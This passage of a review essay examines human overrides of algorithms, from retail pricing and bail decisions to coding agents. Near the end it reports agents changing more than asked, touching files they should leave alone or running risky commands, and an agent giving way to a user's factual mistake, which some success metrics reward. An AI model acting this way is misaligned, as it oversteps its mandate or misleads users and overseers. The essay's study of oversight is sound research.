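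The studies closest to everyday use have the weakest designs. Cohen's two experts worked through a large body of real messages, which is more like a job than an online session of a few minutes, but two people are too few to show what experts in general would learn. Cha's experiment and those of Glickman and Sharot had enough people for proper comparisons, but used simple tasks with two possible answers or a single number to estimate.

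In most of this work, the people who designed the method also tested it. Many of the same researchers built Fusion, ran the case studies and later argued that human control depends on this kind of learning. Cha proposed and tested the method of teaching doctors from the training data. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared their adaptive robot with a role-swapping method that Nikolaidis had helped develop, and they acknowledge that role-swapping had brought other benefits in earlier work with a real robot.

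Designers have good reason to test their own systems, since they may be the only people able to run them. But they also choose the task, the comparison and the measure of success, and each choice can favour their method even if they are honest. A more demanding test of reciprocal learning would have some experts use Fusion and others read the same messages without it, then later have both groups classify new messages unaided. Bar-Ilan University plans to release an open-source version of Fusion, which would let other researchers run such a test.

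## Workplace records of staff overruling algorithms

Companies, courts and public agencies routinely record when staff override algorithms, so researchers can study decisions that had real consequences. Most of these algorithms were fixed decision aids that did not learn from overrides. The records can therefore show whether staff knew something worth teaching, but rarely whether an algorithm would have learned it.

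To judge an override, researchers need to know what would have happened if staff had followed the algorithm. One retailer found out by deliberately ignoring some of its own buyers' overrides.

### The car-parts experiment

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged underperforming parts for removal. The company's buyers could overrule the software and keep a flagged part, and they did so more than half the time.

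For 12 months, the company applied these overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the rest. It split the stores separately for each product, so a buyer's decision to keep a part took effect in one group of stores but not in the other. The difference between the two groups' profits measures the value of the overrides.

Honouring the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account from Kushwaha's employer, George Mason University, covers more than 30,000 products and reports that the effect depended on how long a product had been on the market. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

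The researchers' explanation is that the software had little sales history for a new part, while buyers could learn about its sales from manufacturers' staff. Car dealers do most repairs on cars under warranty and get their parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers' staff find out early which parts are selling. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers talked to these staff all the time. For an older part, the sales history already contains most of what a buyer could learn this way. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't vary buyers' contact with manufacturers.

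A company can tell in advance which products are new, so it could accept overrides only where they tend to help. George Mason University instead suggests having buyers choose the products and the algorithm distribute them among the stores.

Without the experiment, the buyers would have struggled to discover their mistakes, because they couldn't see what another product would have earned in the same space. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a similar problem, modeled by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which a doctor finds out whether a machine was right only after ordering a biopsy. In the model, even a perfectly rational doctor may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it some of the time.

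### Old habits at Zara

Managers who overruled pricing software at the fashion retailer Zara seem mostly to have been following an old rule of thumb, whereas the car-parts buyers had useful information about some products. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales in which the software recommended prices and each country's manager made the final decision. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

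Before the software arrived, managers worked from weekly reports on stock and sales. They usually cut a product's price if it was selling too slowly to sell out before the end of the sale. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. For example, if a shop has 100 shirts and can sell 80 at €20 or all 100 at €15, the higher price brings in €1,600 and the lower one €1,500. A manager focused on unsold stock may still prefer the lower price.

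The managers' overrides fit this habit. The software's median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by 19.9%. Managers were more likely to override a recommendation the longer the stock would take to sell. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores also overrode the software more often, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to rely on it more. The managers' pay depended on revenue, so they had no financial reason to put clearing stock ahead of revenue.

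Zara then began displaying the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on adherence. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed was 9.5 percentage points higher. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) also reports that managers who more often deviated from the recommendations earned less revenue, though differences between their markets could explain this.

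The franchise managers changed their decisions, and perhaps their view of the software, but nobody tested whether they had become better at setting prices without it. If Zara had trained the software on its managers' prices, the software would have reproduced the habit it was meant to replace.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Some people are much better at overruling an algorithm than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. For each of 37,855 cases, an algorithm estimated the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

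A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because fewer defendants are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing judges who released different shares of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see 14% of those released commit misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 16%. Extending the line to a judge who releases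 everyone gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group. The method assumes that the trend stays linear and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, which is the only aim the law allows them.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

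The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, so the difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

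A court can't easily use these results to decide whose overrides to trust, because the override rate doesn't identify the better judges and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to consider the most relevant information that the algorithm leaves out, but they did not test such training.

The less accurate judges did react to outcome feedback from single vivid cases, though one such case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, some of these judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw in the following work periods. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).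 The extra detentions were concentrated among low-risk defendants and brought no detectable change in the misconduct rate. The better judges didn't react in this way.

### Pressures other than the case itself

A judge's willingness to overrule an algorithm can also depend on public scrutiny. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their usual decisions, with no sign that they had learned when the algorithm was right.

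A recommendation may also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This result is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends.

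Practical limits can also affect when staff override. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examines records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers reconstructed the usual assignment rule from the data and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had just become free. They also made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain this. A system trained on these records might link an override to the household's characteristics when it happened because a place was free.

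### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff can catch an algorithm's errors. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For a time, the software misread some of those records and displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

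The workers did not simply follow the displayed score. The table covers reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases that received services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The workers were about twice as likely to investigate when the score was too low, and the investigators who visited the families usually agreed that help was needed. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the software marked some reports as mandatory investigations. Workers could decline these only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake.

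De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records probably helped. The workers could look up a family's history even when the software had misread it, and they had learned to do so before the score existed. Staff hired after the score was introduced may not develop this habit. The errors were often small, and the recalculated score is only a prediction, so a decision that matches it isn't necessarily right.

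The workers' overrides limited the damage but did not fix the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown the data behind each score, although they might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the records.

### What college advisers learn from students

An adviser who meets students regularly can learn things that no database contains. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of such knowledge in an advising programme at Georgia State University. Software flagged students who might be struggling, and specially trained advisers decided what to do. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, those in the programme earned better grades and were more likely to graduate than those with ordinary advisers.

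Over four years, five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending them to career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues compared students whose recorded data were alike. If advisers had acted only on that data and their actions had no effect, students who received an action should have done no better or worse than similar students who didn't. For five types of action, the outcomes differed. These types made up about two thirds of the actions advisers recorded, and the researchers call them plausibly "expertly targeted".

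Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can't establish advisers' expertise by themselves. If an adviser tossed a coin to decide who should see a tutor, and tutoring worked, the tutored students would do better even if the adviser had no expertise. The advisers' notes strengthen the case for expertise because they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which an algorithm working from university records would miss. The study is more about what advisers added to an algorithm's warnings than about cases in which they rejected them, and the software's past risk scores were unavailable.

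### Whether human discretion helps in general

Many governments rely on officials to catch algorithmic errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents and argues that the evidence doesn't support these policies. People tend to reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode release recommendations in ways that increased detention, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

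Green also argues that a human check can make things worse by making a poor algorithm look safe. An agency can praise the algorithm's accuracy when things go well and blame the official in charge when they go badly, even though the official usually had no say in the system's design or purchase.

The average results for the car-parts buyers and the bail judges support Green's scepticism. But the same studies found that overrides improved results for new products and among a minority of judges, so poor average results don't prove that discretion is useless. Green mentions the Allegheny County findings as an exception. Some of the experiments Green relies on took place online, where participants had no case files or colleagues to consult.

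*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants, in which teams of child-protection workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being placed in foster care. Children in this group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

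The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were likely to come to harm, not by following the score. They investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Their notes suggest that, because the score summarised a family's history, they were freer to discuss recent changes. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams considered how much good another investigation would do, while the algorithm predicted only risk. A worker may therefore agree that a family is high-risk but decline to investigate, in which case the override is not evidence that the score was wrong.

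The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because this was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the tool would have outperformed the algorithm alone, but that estimate depends on their modelling. Their trial is still the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm and rely on staff to oversee it.

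### Using what staff know

An organisation that records overrides could try to separate the good ones from the bad. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* at Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose algorithm sets prices unless a manager changes them. Managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they choose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm can vary it by country. The researchers scored each override by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's.

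In an experiment with 32,000 products, blocking only the overrides with poor scores raised profit. In a larger experiment with 650,000 products, blocking every kind of override reduced revenue and did not change profit significantly, because it also removed overrides with good scores, which had been increasing profit. A company can therefore keep some of the benefit of its staff's judgement without accepting every override, although blocking the bad ones doesn't teach the algorithm about fashion.

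Another approach is to use staff knowledge as an input to the prediction. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes research by Ibrahim and colleagues on forecasting how long operations will take. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend giving the algorithm a person's adjustment for information it lacks, rather than the person's whole forecast.

Suppose an algorithm predicts from a patient's records that an operation will take 120 minutes. The surgeon would guess 100 from the same records, because they underestimate routine work, but adds 30 because they know about some scar tissue. Their forecast of 130 combines useful information with their usual underestimate. If the surgeon enters only the 30, the algorithm can add it to its own estimate and predict 150. It can also learn from past operations how much of such adjustments to use. If those operations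 exceeded its estimates by only half of what the surgeon added, it should add 15.

This method works well for forecasting how long operations take because the hospital finds out how long each one took, whichever forecast it used. In decisions about bail or medical treatment, nobody observes the outcome of the rejected action. The method also needs the surgeon to keep adjusting the forecasts, since the algorithm learns how useful the adjustments are but not how to detect scar tissue itself.

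Chen and colleagues also analyse a simpler way to use human knowledge, which is to limit what the algorithm may decide. For example, a petrol station's software might recommend $5.10 a gallon, but the manager caps the price at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. Chen and colleagues show that such a limit usually has no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data. It can help if the algorithm lacks important knowledge, uses the wrong kind of model or receives faulty data. The new car parts are an example of missing knowledge, and Allegheny County's scores are an example of faulty data.

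### Advice that allows for overrides

Even without learning from its users, an algorithm can take into account that they won't always follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that people follow each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise do what they usually do:

what people do = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

When people don't always follow advice, the best recommendation can differ from the best decision. Imagine a new treatment worth 10 points if the doctor also orders a follow-up test, and nothing otherwise. The standard treatment is always worth 6. Without advice, doctors choose the standard treatment, and if they start the new one, they forget the test. If they follow each step of the advice with probability θ, advising the new treatment and then the test is worth 10θ² + 6(1 − θ) points on average.

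| Chance of following each recommendation | Advise the new treatment and test | Advise the standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 5.1 | 6.0 |

Below 60% adherence, the system should recommend the standard treatment, because too many doctors would start the new one and then skip the test. Even rare lapses can matter. If a missed test lost 1,000 points, starting the new treatment would be worth −0.1 on average with doctors who followed 99% of the advice. Adherence at work can be far lower than 99%, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the car-parts buyers overrode 71.24% of their software's recommendations.

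The basic model uses one adherence rate for every situation, though the paper also considers rates that vary. The model doesn't explain why people depart from the advice, so it can't show whether the algorithm or its users need better information. The advice could also hold back people's learning, like the algorithm that left out a test the doctor overrated.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite research by Sun and colleagues on warehouses run by the online retailer Alibaba. Software recommended a box size for each order but didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers often used smaller boxes. The researchers identified orders for which workers were more likely than not to overrule the software, and changed the recommendations for them. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. But workers also sometimes chose boxes larger than the software recommended, possibly to save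 themselves effort, and the software would have learned to recommend those too if it had copied every override.

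## Logs, interviews and surveys of people correcting products in daily use

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in 2011, treated users' overrides as corrections, using each temperature change as evidence of what they wanted at that time of day. It built a heating and cooling schedule in about a week and kept adjusting it afterwards. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

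One man turned down the temperature on his Nest thermostat because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked hot weather. The Nest then treated the change as part of his daily routine, and he had no convenient way to tell it that the change was only for the visit. He said he felt that he had "lost control over it".

Users also struggled to find out what they had taught the Nest. One user's Nest stopped switching to its energy-saving mode when he went out, and he suspected he had told it too often that he was at home. Months later he decided it was in a bad place to detect movement. Another user deleted some temporary changes from his schedule, found that the Nest had stopped learning, and assumed it was his fault. The manufacturer hadn't published the algorithm, so neither could check his theory. In experiments on mental models, by contrast, people usually find out after each round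 whether the system was right.

Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said its learning did not work well. Some changed how they taught it. One man played with the temperature for a week, which produced a "crazy" schedule, so he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day.

An accurate record of people's overrides could still misrepresent their goals. Many participants had hoped to save energy, but they often adjusted the temperature for comfort, so the Nest learned a comfortable but not necessarily efficient schedule. One father set his schedule by hand because he didn't want the device to learn from his family, who he thought made the house too hot or too cold.

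Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging", which would let users mark changes the device shouldn't learn from. They acknowledge that people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, and may not want to label it later. Most of the participants were technically skilled and keen on new devices, so other buyers may have found the Nest even harder to teach.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

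An AI coding agent reads and edits a user's files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Its users can refuse an action, interrupt the agent while it works, or object to the result. Pushback is any message or action that corrects, rejects or stops what the agent is doing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how users' pushback changes as they gain experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default at the time, users had to approve each action but could choose to have all actions approved automatically. The study counts an interruption when a user stops the agent during a turn, which runs from the user's message until the agent stops working.

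| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also have a better sense of when they are needed, which would mean they have learned something about the agent's errors.

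The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit others. For example, people may object as often as before but in a different way. Suppose a user objects in nine turns out of 100, four times by refusing an action at the approval prompt and five times by interrupting. If the user turns the prompts off and makes all nine objections by interrupting, their interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% without any change in judgement, provided that refusals at the prompt don't count as interruptions.

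People may also turn the prompts off because they have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers with a dangerous command disguised as a routine prompt. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% if they had already seen 50 or more prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check of the agent's actions the default on most plans, so later approval rates will be weaker evidence of what users have chosen.

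### Whether users learned when to step in

The experienced users in Anthropic's data are an unusual group. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the experienced ones had reached about 750 sessions by the following February, or roughly five a day. This group doesn't include people who used the agent only occasionally or gave it up.

This selection could produce the rise in automatic approval even if nobody changed their habits. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who always use automatic approval and 80 who never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 become regular users, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% of new users to 40% of regular users.

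Some evidence suggests that such stable differences between people matter. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Novices also seem to give up more easily. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, they abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If novices also abandon the product more often, the remaining users will increasingly be those who were good at directing it from the start.

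Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Anthropic's February study found that interruptions become more common as tasks become more complex. In the later analysis, a message from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not practice with Claude Code, but experienced users' messages could also lead to more actions. If each action had a 1% chance of prompting an interruption, the longer turns alone would raise the share of turns interrupted from 4.9% with five actions to 11.4% with 12.

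The models also changed during the study. Because everyone had signed up recently, a person's five-hundredth session usually involved a later version of the product than their tenth. Better models would give people reason to auto-approve more often, whether or not they had learned anything about the agent's errors, but would not so easily explain why people also interrupted more. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

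Selection, harder tasks and better models could therefore together explain much of the pattern, although people probably do learn something in several hundred sessions. A better test would follow the same people through comparable tasks with the same model and check whether the agent was going wrong when they interrupted, because someone who interrupts more often but at random has not learned when to step in.

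Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Another 7% of interruptions came when users already had enough help to continue alone, and 5% when they had changed their requirements. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or supply context in about 3% of turns.

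### What users object to

Interruptions are a small part of pushback, because people more often wait until the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions that developers agreed to publish along with their code. The first version was released in April 2026, and by September the collection held almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user messages.

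A language model classified whether each message was pushback, using the preceding conversation as context. The three categories it used differ in how much an agent can learn from them.

| Kind of pushback | Example | What the agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The agent changed the wrong file | What to do instead |
| Rejection | Undo the last change | The user doesn't want this, but not why |
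| Failure report | The page still shows an error | The code doesn't work, but not why |

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of these ways in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. A failure report is a form of outcome feedback. Unlike radiologists, programmers can often get this feedback within minutes by running the code.

The 45.7% is a rough estimate. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the model's labels for whether a message was pushback matched theirs 79% of the time. If the model is wrong equally often about pushback and other messages, the true figure is about 43%. If all its errors go in one direction, the figure could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The categories are also broad. Someone who changes their mind and tells the agent to skip the tests is counted as making a "correction", even though the agent did what they had asked.

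The timing of interruptions is weak evidence that users step in at sensible moments. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish a plan and ask to start work, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Objecting to a plan takes less work than undoing the code it leads to. But the software prompts users to decide at that point, so the pattern may reflect its design as much as their judgement.

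Pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The agents may still have improved, because people may have set them harder tasks. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, the estimated market value of an average session's work rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

Wu and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026, adds the developers' own reasons for stepping in. They could choose more than one.

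| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should leave alone | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The most common reasons for intervening concern what the developer wanted, which the agent, like the Nest, may have had no way of detecting. Of the developers who intervened because of misunderstandings, 66% wanted the agent to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. The first group may have learned from experience where the agent tends to go wrong, though people who dislike ambiguity might give both answers regardless of experience.

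Other answers suggest that knowing about a risk doesn't always change what people do. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. These are associations in a voluntary sample, and people who take more risks may hear about more problems.

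The survey also found that about half of developers (51%) sometimes work without an agent because they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Another 38% do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work themselves. Developers don't correct the agent on these tasks, so it can't learn from some of the cases where it most needs to improve.

### Missing outcomes

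Neither an objection in a log nor the lack of one proves whether the agent was right. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced remained in the version users saved, rising to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code. The agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or users may have checked it less.

The collection misses some failures because the software doesn't publish the log if a developer gives up on a session and saves no code. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software, and the rest come from early adopters working on public projects. Disagreements may be quite different at companies with private code.

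Researchers can't easily use these logs to measure a user's skill either. In Anthropic's analysis, sessions by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic compared similar tasks in the same month, so an easier mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But a model judged expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so users whose corrections worked would probably look more expert. The analysis also compares different people, so it can't show that anyone became more expert by correcting an agent.

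Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with them. In the survey, 83% of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, but nobody timed their work or tested their skills without an agent.

### Replaying sessions with a different agent

A log also can't show what the user would have done if the agent had behaved differently. For example, a user's complaint that the agent saved its changes too early makes no sense in a replay where a new agent waits. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this by simulating the user.

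Their program first infers from the recording what the user wanted, what counted as success, and what prompted each request. In a replay, a language model checks the new agent's work against these inferences after every turn and writes the user's next message. The simulated user therefore objects to an early save only if the new agent makes one.

To test the simulation, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. They instructed one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. The score combined the share of goals the agent met with the number of messages the user had to send:

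score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals in a session where the real user sent five follow-up messages after the opening request. It scores 1.2 if the simulated user sends three follow-ups and 0.6 if the simulated user sends seven. The agent that avoided the disputed actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With the other simulators the researchers tried, its advantage could have been due to chance.

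This suggests that real objections contain information that could help another agent. It doesn't show that the objections were correct, because the goals come from the user's own session. The simulation also assumes that users accepted everything they didn't object to, and in 52.2% of replays the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested.

Replays may be more useful for teaching people about agents. Sixteen users each supplied one of their own sessions, predicted how three agents would rank on it, and then read the replays without knowing which agent was which. Fourteen changed their rankings, and twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Four planned to change how they direct agents. These results show changes in users' views of the systems, based on up to three turns with each agent. The study didn't follow up to see whether their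 choices improved.

### Turning corrections into rules

A coding agent may follow a user's correction for the rest of a session, but the underlying model doesn't change, so the user normally has to repeat the correction in the next session unless someone saves it. One remedy is memory-based teaching, which stores users' corrections as text, though an agent can find a stored correction and still not follow it.

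Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, used records of one person's work with coding agents to test whether models follow earlier corrections. They chose 19 tasks in which those corrections should have applied and checked 29 preferences, such as removing temporary files. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no reminder, 42.5% with Mem0, a general memory system, and 54.0% with the relevant rules written into their instructions. When each rule also came with explicit conditions and a check on the result, the models followed 70.1%.

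TellOnce automates this last approach without retraining the model. Suppose a developer tells an agent to explain in a comment why it has used any temporary workaround in the current project. TellOnce handles the correction as follows:

1. It decides whether the message contains a lasting requirement or only an instruction for the current task.
2. It works out what the agent should do, where the rule applies, and any conditions or exceptions. This rule applies to one project.
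3. It compares the rule with those it has already stored, and adds, revises or replaces rules as needed.
4. It prepares a check. A simple program can verify some rules, while others need a language model to judge the result. If no reliable check is possible, a clear rule remains as written guidance and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
5. It tests the check on made-up examples of obeying the rule, breaking it, and cases where it doesn't apply.
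6. In later tasks, it gives the agent the relevant rules and checks its work. It can block an action or ask the agent to revise its output.

The second step deals with the problem of the visiting daughter. TellOnce tries to infer an exception from the user's words, whereas with exception flagging the user would have to mark it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system with simulated users, who corrected the agents during a learning period and then stopped. The table shows the share of answers that violated at least one of the user's preferences in two sets of new tasks. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

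| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

Much of the improvement came from storing clear rules. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, supplying the relevant rules as text reduced violations to 49.8%, and adding checks and revisions reduced them to 34.7%. The checks added little on MemoryArena.

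Following preferences more closely hardly changed the agents' task scores, as one would expect if most corrections concern how a person likes things done. In a separate test, simulated users gave feedback about errors and missing requirements in 60 programming tasks. On 49 new tasks, the quality of the agent's first attempt rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. Lessons about how to solve a problem therefore carried over, but much less than lessons about preferences. Real users would be less consistent than simulated ones with fixed profiles, and the main tests did not include people who repeatedly change their minds.

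### When the agent gives way to a mistaken user

Users know their own preferences best, but they can be wrong about facts. Suppose an agent writes a correct JavaScript program in which January is month 0, as the language's date functions require. The developer thinks January is month 1 and tells the agent to fix it. The agent complies, and the program now puts every date a month late.

In the contradiction matrix, this is a case where only the system was right, so the developer should have learned something. But once the agent gives way, the developer no longer sees a disagreement and has no reason to reconsider. The agent's apology may make them more confident in the mistake. If they later find that the dates are wrong, they may blame the agent for their own error.

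The exchange can also harm the system, which may learn the developer's mistake. TellOnce could store the mistake as a project rule and then ask the agent to revise correct code. Its tests establish whether a check matches what the user said, not whether the user was right. Even if the system stores nothing, the session log contains what looks like a successful correction, which a company might later use for training.

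Common measures of success can hide the problem. Anthropic's analysis treats a user's explicit approval as evidence that a session succeeded and their pushback as evidence of trouble. The score in SWE-WhatIf falls when the user has to send more messages. An agent that explains why January is month 0 may therefore score worse than one that makes the change without comment, at least until someone discovers the error.

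A system that gives way can also teach people to disregard its advice. When people refused to switch and the table-carrying robot gave way, most of them refused again in the next task. A developer whose agent always backs down could likewise stop taking its objections seriously.

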